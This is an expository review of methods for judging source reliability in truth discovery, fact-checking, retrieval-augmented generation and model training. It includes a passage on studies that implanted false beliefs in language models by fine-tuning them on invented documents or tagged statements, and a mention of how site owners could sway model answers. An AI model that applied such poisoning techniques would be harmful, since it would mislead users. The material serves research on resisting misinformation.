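With ten possible false answers, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 90, or 4.50, and a source that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 15, or 2.71. Two of the weaker sources that agree have a combined weight of 5.42, so they outvote the better source. If no other source votes, the pair's answer has a 69% probability of being correct and the better source's answer has 28%. The pair's agreement counts for less when there are fewer possible answers, as with the witnesses who had to identify a house. With fewer than four false answers, the better source outvotes the pair. On a yes-or-no question, its weight is 2.20 and theirs is 0.81.

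The method can fail badly when most sources share an error. Suppose five websites list the year in which each of ten dams was completed. Two of the sites get every year right. The other three took their dates from a faulty register and give the same wrong years for four of the dams. If every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8, the wrong years win by three votes to two and get a probability of 98%. The program then raises the accuracy of the three bad sites to 99% and lowers that of the two good ones to 61%. After a few more rounds, the figures settle at 100% for the bad sites and 60% for the good ones, the reverse of their true accuracies.

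Copy detection, which Dong and colleagues added to this loop in 2009, can help if the program detects that the three sites share an origin. A better starting guess can also help. If somebody has checked a few dates, and the program starts with accuracies of 0.95 for the good sites and 0.6 for the bad ones, the same calculation ends with the right years and accuracies.

### Scoring the web by its facts

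The best-known attempt to weigh sources across the whole web came from Google. Search engines had long judged pages partly by how many other pages linked to them. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) pointed out that links mostly measure popularity, and that gossip sites often score well on them. They proposed scoring a page by the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct, so a page is not penalized for having few facts as long as they are right.

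Programs called extractors found the facts by turning each page's text into simple statements such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Far more errors came from the extractors than from the pages. In the researchers' example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extractors of varying quality read these eight pages and produce 12 reports of each nationality, so counting each report as a vote would produce a tie.

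An extractor relays what a page says and can misreport it, even when the page is accurate. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated the extractors' errors separately from the pages' errors. Their program first works out what each page probably contains, giving more weight to extractors that seldom invent facts. It then counts each page's vote once. For example, if four pages say Obama is American and two say he is Kenyan, the probabilities are 99.5% for American and 0.4% for Kenyan, assuming every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible false answers.

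The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. More than a billion pages had yielded only one fact each, too few to judge a page by, so the program could pool pages from the same website. It could also take its starting accuracies from Freebase, a public database of facts, which made it less likely to settle on wrong answers. But nobody had yet made copy detection work for billions of sources, so the program could still accept an error that most sites had copied. The score also covers only facts simple enough for an extractor, such as a politician's nationality, so a website with a high score could still give terrible medical advice.

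### Judging documents by their agreement

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the documents that a language model reads, using only their text. It converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the document a position in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. It then assumes that a perfectly true document would also have a position in this space, and rates documents as more credible the closer they are to it.

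Nobody knows where the true document is, but its distance from the others can be calculated if their errors are independent. In that case, the squared distance between two documents is, on average, the sum of their squared distances from the truth. With three documents, this gives

*squared distance of document 1 from the truth = (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃) ÷ 2*

where *d₁₂* is the squared distance between documents 1 and 2, and so on. If the three squared distances are 3, 5 and 6, the documents' own squared distances from the truth are 1, 2 and 4. Credibility is 1 divided by this figure, so the documents score 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

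Copies break this calculation. Suppose documents 1 and 2 are copies of one false report, and document 3 is accurate and differs from both by 6. The copies' estimated distance from the truth is then (0 + 6 − 6) ÷ 2 = 0, which makes them infinitely credible, while the accurate document's is 6. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but argue that this is rare in practice. It is probably more common on obscure subjects, where a few sites that republish one another can supply most of the search results.

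The researchers tested CrEst with three fairly small models on five sets of questions. When the prompt labelled each document as having low, medium or high credibility, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.3% on a set of real search queries. Gemma 7B's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 73.8% on the same questions but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on another set. A rival method, which has the model reason about each document's relevance, did better than CrEst alone on four of the five sets with the third model, Mistral Nemo.

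These results may have little to do with credibility. The questions mostly test whether a system can find the passage that contains the answer, and an irrelevant passage will also differ in meaning from the rest. Adila and colleagues also ran a harder test, replacing the right answer with a wrong one in 20% to 80% of the documents. CrEst was less affected by this than the rival method. But changing one name in a long passage hardly changes its overall meaning, so it isn't clear how the credibility score could have identified the altered documents.

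### From one encyclopedia to the open web

Early research on fact verification treated a single source as correct, so systems did not have to weigh sources. FEVER, a dataset that James Thorne and colleagues published in 2018, contains about 185,000 claims that people wrote by adapting sentences from Wikipedia. A system must check each claim against Wikipedia alone. This tests reading and search well, but a system that correctly spotted an error in Wikipedia would lose marks for it.

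AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull et al., 2023) moved closer to real fact-checking. It has 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from web searches and a separate verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The web contains far worse sources than Wikipedia, but the systems rarely checked their sources. According to *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026), they often treat evidence as credible because of factors such as its position in the search results.

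Search programs rank pages mainly by relevance to the query, and early models seem to have judged evidence in much the same way. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They tested models including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant by pairing a passage for "yes" with a passage for "no" and recording which one the model's answer agreed with. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the answer agreed with it.

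Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" passages to see what raised their win rates. Adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting a passage in a neutral tone, made little difference or lowered the win rate. Adding a line at the top to say that the text was about the question raised it substantially. The researchers compared each edit with a meaningless one, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, so extra text alone does not explain the effect.

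A reader might have been right to ignore the references, because another language model had added them. The researchers also left out each page's address and date, so the models could consider the source only if the passage mentioned it. The experiment still shows how easily a website owner could influence the models of that time. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

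### Background checks on news sources

Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, set out to have models look up who owns an unfamiliar news site, as a careful reader would. In an early trial, a popular chatbot had denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. A media background check is a short text about a source's owners, funding, political leanings and past errors. It covers much of what courts and historians ask about a source's interests and track record, but the reader must decide what to conclude from it.

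Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 such checks from Media Bias / Fact Check, a website run by volunteers, and tested whether models could write similar ones. The model first wrote a draft from memory. A program then ran seven web searches about the source, excluding the volunteers' own site, and extracted short answers from the results. The model added these answers to the draft one at a time.

GPT-3.5's checks included 22.7% of the facts in the volunteers' versions without the searches and 26.1% with them. The automatic scoring is imperfect, and gave the volunteers' own checks only 84.1% when it compared them with themselves, but most of the information was still missing. In ten checks that Schlichtkrull examined by hand, the most common omission was the name of a person or organisation, such as the site's editor.

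Thin background checks still proved useful. Schlichtkrull showed 11 researchers pairs of answers that GPT-4 had written from a single web document, one with a background check and one without. They preferred the answer with the check 165 times out of 220 and the one without it 26 times. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading (1.57 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale). When the researchers had to answer questions themselves from two conflicting sources, they found that a check made it easier to decide which source to trust. These are opinions, and the experiment did not measure whether the preferred answers were more often correct.

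Two years later, the task is still far from solved. Nichols and colleagues gathered 21,921 web documents about 200 news sources so that researchers could compare models on the same evidence without paying for searches. They tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini. With access to the documents, the models included between 24.6% and 29.9% of the facts in the volunteers' checks. GPT-4o-mini included the most, and GPT-5-mini included 27.8%. However, GPT-5-mini contradicted 5.5% of the facts, compared with 7% to 10% for the other models.

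None of the eight models is among the strongest of 2026, so these figures may understate what is now possible. The documents helped surprisingly little, adding at most three percentage points, even though the collection included pages that the volunteers had cited. This may be partly because an older program picks short extracts from the documents before the model sees them.

Background checks also depend on someone having weighed other sources. The volunteers at Media Bias / Fact Check can be wrong, and a check that a model writes from web searches may rest on pages as doubtful as the one it describes. Schlichtkrull accepts that each check relies on sources that need checking in turn, without end, and that a check can establish trust only for a reader who already trusts some sources.

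### Filter, rank or label?

A developer who has good information about each source could give it to the search program, the ranking program or the model itself. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared all three options in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They searched the web for evidence on 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had settled. GPT-4 judged that the results disagreed for 611 of the claims, and human annotators confirmed the disagreement for 287 of those.

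Of the 287 claims, 82% were false, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time. The table therefore uses macro-F1, which is the average of separate scores for true and false claims, with 100 being perfect. The information about sources came from Media Bias / Fact Check.

| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
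| Remove documents from unreliable sources | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add a credibility score to the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Show the model each source's background | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Showing the model a source's background was the only method that helped all three models, and the gains were small. Factoring credibility into the ranking made every model worse. A highly credible newspaper may not cover a particular claim, so moving it up the list can push out the page with the evidence. Ge and colleagues add that a single score loses most of the detail in a background check. A state news agency may be unreliable on its government's wars but reliable on football results, and a model can allow for that only if it is told who the agency is.

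The background checks were also more useful when people wrote them. Ge and colleagues filled gaps in the volunteers' coverage with model-written checks and saw no clear improvement. Their models were small and date from 2024 or earlier. In the experiments on repeated reports, stronger models made better use of explicit information about where reports came from, so they might gain more from the same background checks.

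Ranking by source can still look good in a favourable setting. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a collection of 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. Their system multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type of source:

*score = similarity × reliability*

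Reliability is set by hand at 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-written text. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.6 therefore scores 0.57 and ranks above an AI-written post with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.27.

Over ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%. The misleading share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. This is a weak result, given that every misleading document in the test had one of the lowest reliability values. The system reorders only the 15 documents most similar to the question, so it may have had too few good ones to choose from.

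Ten questions are too few to support firm conclusions, and the researchers ran no significance test. The method also assumes that every document is labeled honestly. When the researchers labeled misleading documents as a better type of source, the system had more trouble keeping them out. Srba and colleagues also note that credibility assessment has no standard scale. Nobody can say whether a government report deserves 0.90 or 0.80, and all reports of one type get the same value however often their authors have been wrong.

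### Choosing the collection in advance

A developer can avoid judging sources one by one by limiting the system to documents that experts have already approved. Einarsson and colleagues compared this approach with open web search in an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Reviewers judged that 91.5% of the answers from the web addressed the question, compared with only 48.5% of those from the approved articles. When the approved articles didn't cover a question, the model usually reported this, which is arguably right for a public service.

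Among the answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the approved articles fit to publish with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the approved articles may have covered the easier questions.

A reviewer who judged only the text of the web answers would have missed many of the bad sources. Answers that cited a source the reviewers objected to were not significantly worse at addressing the question, staying on the subject or avoiding invented facts. Most objections were raised by only one reviewer each, and all the reviewers were social science students, so another panel might have objected to different sources.

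Asking the model to choose better sources had a limited effect. The instructions for web search included a list of trusted websites. When Einarsson and colleagues ran the same questions with and without the list in a separate experiment, the list raised the share of citations that went to listed sites from 12% to 21%. Small technical changes may matter as much as the instructions. The service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, in 287 web answers. The experiment used the same model and questions a few days later but collected the citations in a different format. There, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it.

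Even a well-chosen list of websites can be too crude. Reviewers objected to eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream news site that most Icelanders consider politically independent. Every citation they called untrustworthy was to an opinion piece by a member of the public, which Vísir publishes separately from its news. Langlois and Seignobos's advice to judge each statement on its own applies here too.

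### Telling the user that sources disagree

If a system can't decide which source is right, it can at least report the disagreement. *ConflictScore* measures how often models fail to do this. A program breaks an answer into separate claims and checks each claim against every document. It labels a document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and a claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first of two scores is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the average, over all claims, of

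*contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)*

Lower scores are better. An answer that "everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with documents that mention people with severe allergies. An answer that most people should get vaccinated, with exceptions for some allergies, can agree with all the documents.

The measure's developers had three models write 100 reports each from conflicting documents. With ordinary instructions, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's reports were in conflict. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and mention disagreements lowered this only to 50%, and for Qwen3-32B the share rose from 54% to 56%. The measure itself may partly explain these results. If a report states that the engineer found cracks and that the owner denies it, the program may split this into two claims, each of which some document contradicts. A report that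 attributes every statement, as a historian would, could then score worse than a vague one.

Conflict scores were more useful as feedback. The developers had models answer the TruthfulQA questions using web pages, told them where the pages disagreed, and let them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it received only a general instruction to consider the evidence carefully. On questions where its pages conflicted, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

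Because ConflictScore does not account for the reliability of sources, the feedback can also mislead a model. One question asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. Chewing gum is legal there, although importing and selling it are illegal. The model first answered correctly, but changed its answer after the feedback because four of the ten pages, all of which looked authoritative, said chewing gum was illegal.

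## Training models to weigh sources

A system can label, rank or remove documents, but how much a label changes the answer depends on how developers trained the model. Training has several stages, and a model can learn something different about sources at each stage.

### What next-word prediction rewards

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the word that the author wrote, whether or not it was true. The penalty for each prediction is

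*loss = −ln(probability given to the word that comes next)*

Suppose half of the texts about dams are owners' press releases and half are inspection reports, and each contains a sentence beginning "The wall is" that continues with either "sound" or "cracked". The next word is "sound" in 95% of the press releases, whatever the state of the wall, and in 60% of the inspection reports. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of document does best by giving "sound" a probability of 77.5%, for an average loss of 0.53. A model that can distinguish them can reduce the loss to 0.44. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning which words each kind of document tends to use. Knowing which walls are cracked would help it predict the inspection reports, but in a press release it should still predict "sound".

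Training on text prediction may explain why models know a lot about sources but use little of that knowledge when they answer questions. To predict a tabloid's text, a model has to learn that the tabloid exaggerates, but nothing in the loss makes it discount the tabloid when a user asks what happened. The loss does reward truth somewhat, because accurate texts describe the same world and a fact from one helps to predict the others. Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding fits this account: bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at following the more reliable outlet.

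A model's preferences among sources are hard to trace to particular texts. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in several large collections of training text. The counts did not match the models' rankings of the outlets. However, the collections were stand-ins for the models' real training data, which is not public.

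### Marking text with its origin

If pretraining discards information about where text came from, developers can add that information to the text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simple version with invented biographies. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths was junk, made up of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. The researchers then measured how much the model had stored about the first group.

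| Training text | Information stored about the useful group |
|---|---|
| No junk, 100 exposures | full amount |
| Junk, 100 exposures | as little as a twentieth |
| Junk, 300 exposures | about a third |
| Junk, 1,000 exposures | about three quarters |
| Junk, 100 exposures, a special symbol before each useful text | about half |
| Junk, 300 exposures, the same symbol | full amount |

The model was never told what the symbol meant, but it learned that text with the symbol was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li expect domain names such as wikipedia.org to work the same way.

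But the symbol marked repetition rather than truth, since the junk biographies were no less accurate than the useful ones and only appeared less often. When the junk described just 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm. On the real web, a model might treat a group of sites that republish the same falsehoods hundreds of times as an excellent source.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real web pages. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out for the last 10% so that the finished model would also work without one. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7.

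When the researchers replaced every domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7, and short machine-written descriptions of each page's topic did almost as well. The benefit seems to come from knowing which pages belong together, not from knowing that one site is an encyclopedia and another a forum.

The names did let users steer the finished model. It got 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions right when the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, came before the question, compared with 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and 54.7% with no address. So the model had learned something about the quality of answers on each kind of site. But the user supplies the address, and invented ones such as factquizmaster.com also helped, so the model was answering in the manner of a named site rather than deciding which sources to believe.

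Origin markers can also let a model report where it learned something. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each of 100,000 invented documents an identifier and trained a small model on the documents and identifiers together. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach the model to follow each answer with the supporting document's identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half. In one of the better versions, which repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers.

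That is a fair result for a small model choosing among 100,000 documents, but a single identifier at the start or end of a document hardly worked unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer, and the model had to see each document with its sentences in several different orders. Each fact also appeared in only one document, so no two sources disagreed. Khalifa and colleagues' model learned to trace a claim to its source, but the experiment didn't test whether it would give a better document more weight.

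### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing trust itself. They gave famous people made-up names and used definitions to link the two, such as one stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the names of two sources.

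In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions of people from two sources (such as "xyz was a queen"), along with questions and answers about those people. The answers always matched one source's definitions and never the other's. In the second stage, the model saw new definitions from both sources, with no questions or answers to check them against.

When the researchers then asked about the new names, the model did better on those the reliable source had defined. The strings were random, so the difference could only have come from the first stage. The model had learned how much to learn from each source, although training never directly rewarded it for this. The effect was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with different random strings. It was stronger in larger models and became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

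The model also treated the sources more differently as the strings became more informative about accuracy, and treated them alike when the strings carried no such information. When one source was right 95% of the time and the other was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's wrong definitions more than the unreliable source's right ones, even though it had seen answers that contradicted those wrong definitions and supported the right ones.

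Other results fit less well with the idea that the model was weighing sources sensibly. It still learned some of what the unreliable source had stated, which made its answers slightly worse. When the researchers added a third source with no track record, the model was better at naming the people defined by that source than those defined by the source with the perfect record. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the result reversed when they ran both stages together.

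It is also unclear how the model does this. One hypothesis is that, after the first stage, a definition from the reliable source and the answers that go with it push the model's parameters in more similar directions, so learning the definition also improves the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this similarity and found the expected difference, but they don't regard the question as settled. They also used only toy data, so the effect still needs testing on the kind of text that real models learn from.

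### Credible names and warning labels

One experiment with more realistic text found no such effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that all supported one false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and respected, fictional, or absent, but this made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Adoption depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly.

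If ordinary pretraining taught models to learn more from respected institutions, this experiment should have had a good chance of detecting it. The main doubt is that all 40,000 documents agreed, so a more respected source may have added little.

Telling a model that a claim is false doesn't reliably stop the model from believing it either. When Slocum and colleagues added disclaimers to the documents, belief fell only for the most absurd claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced their random strings with plain "is" and "is not". When asked who a made-up name referred to, the model had learned more from the "is" statements, but these had no such advantage on questions about the person's life, such as which country they had lived in.

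*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, a 2025 position paper, proposes devoting 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning text to fact-checked false claims, each with a label and a correction. The findings on disclaimers suggest that the label alone would do little. The correction may well do more, because it gives the model something true to learn in place of the falsehood.

How much a model appears to have absorbed also depends on how it is tested. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true documents. Direct questions can also miss damage. Some models trained on misleading posts about the Australian bushfires no longer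 repeated the posts' inflated number of arson arrests, but still said that police had arrested people for arson.

Models can learn to rely on a label, but they may then rely on it too much. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept any statement that carries a particular tag. The models also accepted tagged statements from collections not used in the training, most of them implausible, such as the claim that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. After the last stage of training, models from three families accepted 74% to 100% of these statements without attributing them to the prompt. The tag overrode what the models already knew, whereas a reader who weighs sources would consider both.

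### Keeping "someone said it" apart from "it is true"

Most of these problems arise because a model stores "the owner said the wall is sound" and "the wall is sound" in much the same way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI that would keep the two separate. It would treat a text as an observation that needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that what the text states is true, and others include that the writer was mistaken or had a motive to mislead.

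In the earlier example, a model of this kind could assign a 95% probability to the word "sound" in the owner's press release and still think it only 60% likely that the wall is sound. The press release would read the same whether or not the wall is sound, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

The 2025 paper sets out a research plan but includes no experiment on whether a trained model can keep the two kinds of statement apart. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, that year to develop the design. A practical difficulty is that a person or program would have to decide which sentences in the training text to treat as reports and which as established facts, as historians have to do with a document.

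### Training on how much each report should count

Fine-tuning is more direct, because developers choose the examples. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Ruotong Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to use labels that rate each retrieved document's credibility, a method they called credibility-aware generation. These models performed better than ordinary ones when many of the documents were misleading or irrelevant. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that such ratings should not decide a fact-checker's verdict, partly because people can reasonably dispute them.

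In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on how much each report should change the answer. Their method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, uses short invented cases with exact solutions. In one case, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior probability is 65%. Ava, who got 8 of 10 earlier measurements right, checks the valve and records that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and, without making a measurement, also records that it is open.

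The solution uses Laplace's formula to calculate Ava's expected reliability as 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. Ava's report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability from 65% to 85%. Cleo's report leaves the probability at 85%. A reader who mistook it for a second measurement as good as Ava's would calculate 94%.

Now suppose Dara, who got six of nine earlier measurements right, independently checks the valve and finds it open. Dara's report has a ratio of 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75.

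| Reports | Correct probability that the valve is open |
|---|---|
| Ava measures | 84.8% |
| Ava measures, Cleo repeats | 84.8% |
| Ava measures, Dara measures | 90.7% |
| Ava measures, Cleo repeats, Dara measures | 90.7% |

Ordinary training would show the model such transcripts one at a time, each with its correct probability. Huang and colleagues also train on the relations between them. An invariance term penalises the model if Cleo's repetition changes its answer, either before or after Dara's measurement. An update term penalises it if Dara's measurement has the wrong effect when it comes after Cleo's repetition. An order term penalises it if swapping two measurements matters. The whole is

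*loss = task + 4 × invariance + 2 × update + order*

where "task" is the ordinary training on correct probabilities. The model's answer here is how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" as its next word, expressed as the logarithm of the odds.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 sets of related transcripts, three times each. They compared the results with those of ordinary training on the same sets.

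| | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, new method | Phi-4-mini, ordinary | Phi-4-mini, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Sensitivity to copy versus new measurement (ideal: 1) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The error in the first row fell by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi, and the drift fell by 91% and 89%, respectively. A drift of 1.01 moves a model from 50% to 73% even though it has learned nothing new, while a drift of 0.09 moves it to 52%.

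The last row of the table shows that the models did not avoid drift simply by ignoring every new report. It compares two transcripts that differ only in whether the same person's report of the same result is described as a copy or as a new measurement. A model that ignored the description would score 0. The new method raised both models' scores most of the way to 1, and they still responded to new measurements about as accurately as after ordinary training.

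The invariance and update terms have different effects. In a separate test on Qwen, a version without the update and order terms had about as little drift as the full method, but its error in responding to new evidence was 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the full method. Some of that gap may come from the extra transcripts that the update term adds.

Huang and colleagues also simulated people who repeat the model's answers back to it, and who do so more often when it sounds confident. After three rounds with no new evidence, Qwen's answer had drifted 71% less than it did after ordinary training, and Phi's had drifted 91% less.

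However, the comparison unfairly favors the method. Ordinary training used seven transcripts from each set, none of which contains a relay, so it may have taught the models to treat every further report as new information. A fairer comparison would have included the relays in ordinary training too, each with its correct probability.

The averages also obscure how much less the new method helped with unfamiliar numbers. It cut the error by 69% to 92% when the researchers changed the subject matter, the wording or the pattern of relays. When they used prior probabilities and track records absent from training, it cut the error by only 11% for Qwen and 14% for Phi, and the models' probability estimates became slightly less accurate. The models learned fairly well that a relay adds nothing, but not how to turn an unfamiliar track record into a likelihood ratio.

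Every prompt gives the provenance of each report. For example, Cleo's report cites Ava's, and the prompt includes a note that Cleo took no measurement. Huang and colleagues wrote a simple program that solved all 16,800 transcripts using only the prompts. The training teaches a model to use provenance that someone else has established and to assume it is correct.

### Beliefs or only behaviour

A model could give good answers in such tests without internally representing anything like a probability. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined this in models that recommend flights, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. In each of five rounds, a user picks one of three flights, and the model has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about features such as price and duration.

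The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one fine-tuned on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program and the other on the flights that users actually chose. The program's recommendations are sometimes wrong because a few choices don't fully reveal a user's preferences. The first model agreed with the program's best choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the second and 33% for guessing. The first model's mistakes were also more sensible, since it gave much of its probability to the program's second choice.

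Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs by training probes, simple programs that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. The probes could predict the user's likely preferences from both models, but more accurately from the first. Such information may be present without affecting the answer, so the researchers also overwrote it with the pattern of activity that goes with a particular preference, such as a strong dislike of high prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The first model scored 77% on this test, and the second scored 52%, which is close to chance.

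They then gave the preferences they had read from each model to the Bayesian program, which used them to choose the best flight. For the first model, this raised accuracy only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of its beliefs. For the second, accuracy rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had useful information it wasn't using, much as some models identify the source with the better track record but then disregard it.

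Training on Bayesian answers therefore seems to install beliefs that the model partly uses, and not just a habit of giving the right answers. But inserting a preference worked only when the researchers changed many parts of the model at once, and even then the effect was well short of perfect. The task also has no unreliable witnesses or copied reports, and nobody has run these tests on Huang and colleagues' models.

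If the result does carry over, developers' choice of what to count as the correct answer matters. An obvious way to teach source weighing is to show a model many disputes and reward it for picking the side that turned out to be true. But a good source is sometimes wrong, and each such case would push the model to trust it less. These errors should average out over enough cases. Developers could avoid them by using a probability calculated from the evidence as the correct answer, but usually only invented cases provide one.

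### Tests for a general rule

A model that has learned to weigh sources should be able to weigh sources it never saw in training. *TRACE* (2025), a system that scores the reliability of web articles, put 80% of its sources, with all their articles, into the training set and kept the rest for choosing and testing the model. This separation is necessary because a model could otherwise score well just by remembering which sites are bad.

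A stricter test would leave whole kinds of source out of training. The fine-tuning against repetition in *Whose Facts Win?* passed a modest version of this test, since it also worked for kinds of source that were not in its training examples. Huang and colleagues changed the names and subjects, but their sources were always people with a count of right and wrong measurements. Researchers could test a model trained on these with an anonymous letter, or with a sensor that fails in cold weather. They could then swap two sources' records, as Zhang and colleagues did, to see whether the model's answer depends on those records.

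Another test would leave out the provenance. The model would receive Ava's and Cleo's reports without being told that Cleo took no measurement, and would have to infer this from a shared mistake or an odd detail. The test should include independent reports that happen to look alike, or a model could pass by treating all similar texts as copies. It should also include false descriptions of provenance. Huang and colleagues point out that missing, misleading and contradictory descriptions are different problems, and that each needs its own rule for what counts as a good answer.

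Real documents are even harder because nobody can calculate the correct probability, but researchers can still test the relations that Huang and colleagues trained on. Medical reviewers often know which papers describe the same trial, and newspapers often credit the agency that supplied a story. If researchers remove those credits, a second and third reprint of the wire story about the dam should not change a model's answer once it has read the first. The engineer's note should then change the answer about as much as it would have without the extra reprints.

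## Whether courts and historians are good teachers

Training a model to weigh sources requires a standard of good judgement, and courts and historians have worked on theirs for centuries. They have also made serious mistakes. European courts once weighed evidence by fixed numerical rules, which led them to torture suspects. Trial rules also serve purposes other than finding the truth. In experiments, both jurors and historians have done worse than their reputations suggest.

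### Proof by arithmetic

In 1215 the Catholic Church banned priests from taking part in ordeals, in which God was supposed to reveal guilt through hot iron or water. Lawyers in continental Europe replaced ordeals with rules drawn from Roman and church law, now called the Roman-canon system. A court could impose death or maiming only with full proof, which meant two unimpeachable eyewitnesses or a confession.

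Langbein (1978), in *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, gives the example of a suspect who runs from a murdered man's house and is found with the bloody dagger and the stolen goods. No court could convict him on that evidence, because nobody saw the killing. But the dagger and the goods each counted as a quarter proof, and together they made a half proof, the same as one eyewitness. A half proof allowed the court to torture him for a confession.

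The jurists did try to make these confessions reliable. The magistrate was not supposed to suggest answers. If the suspect said he had buried the dagger under an oak tree, someone was supposed to dig there. The suspect also had to repeat the confession a day or so later without torture, but if he took it back, the court could torture him again. Langbein argues that the strict standard of proof led to the torture. Courts could almost never meet that standard for secret crimes, so they used a method they knew was defective.

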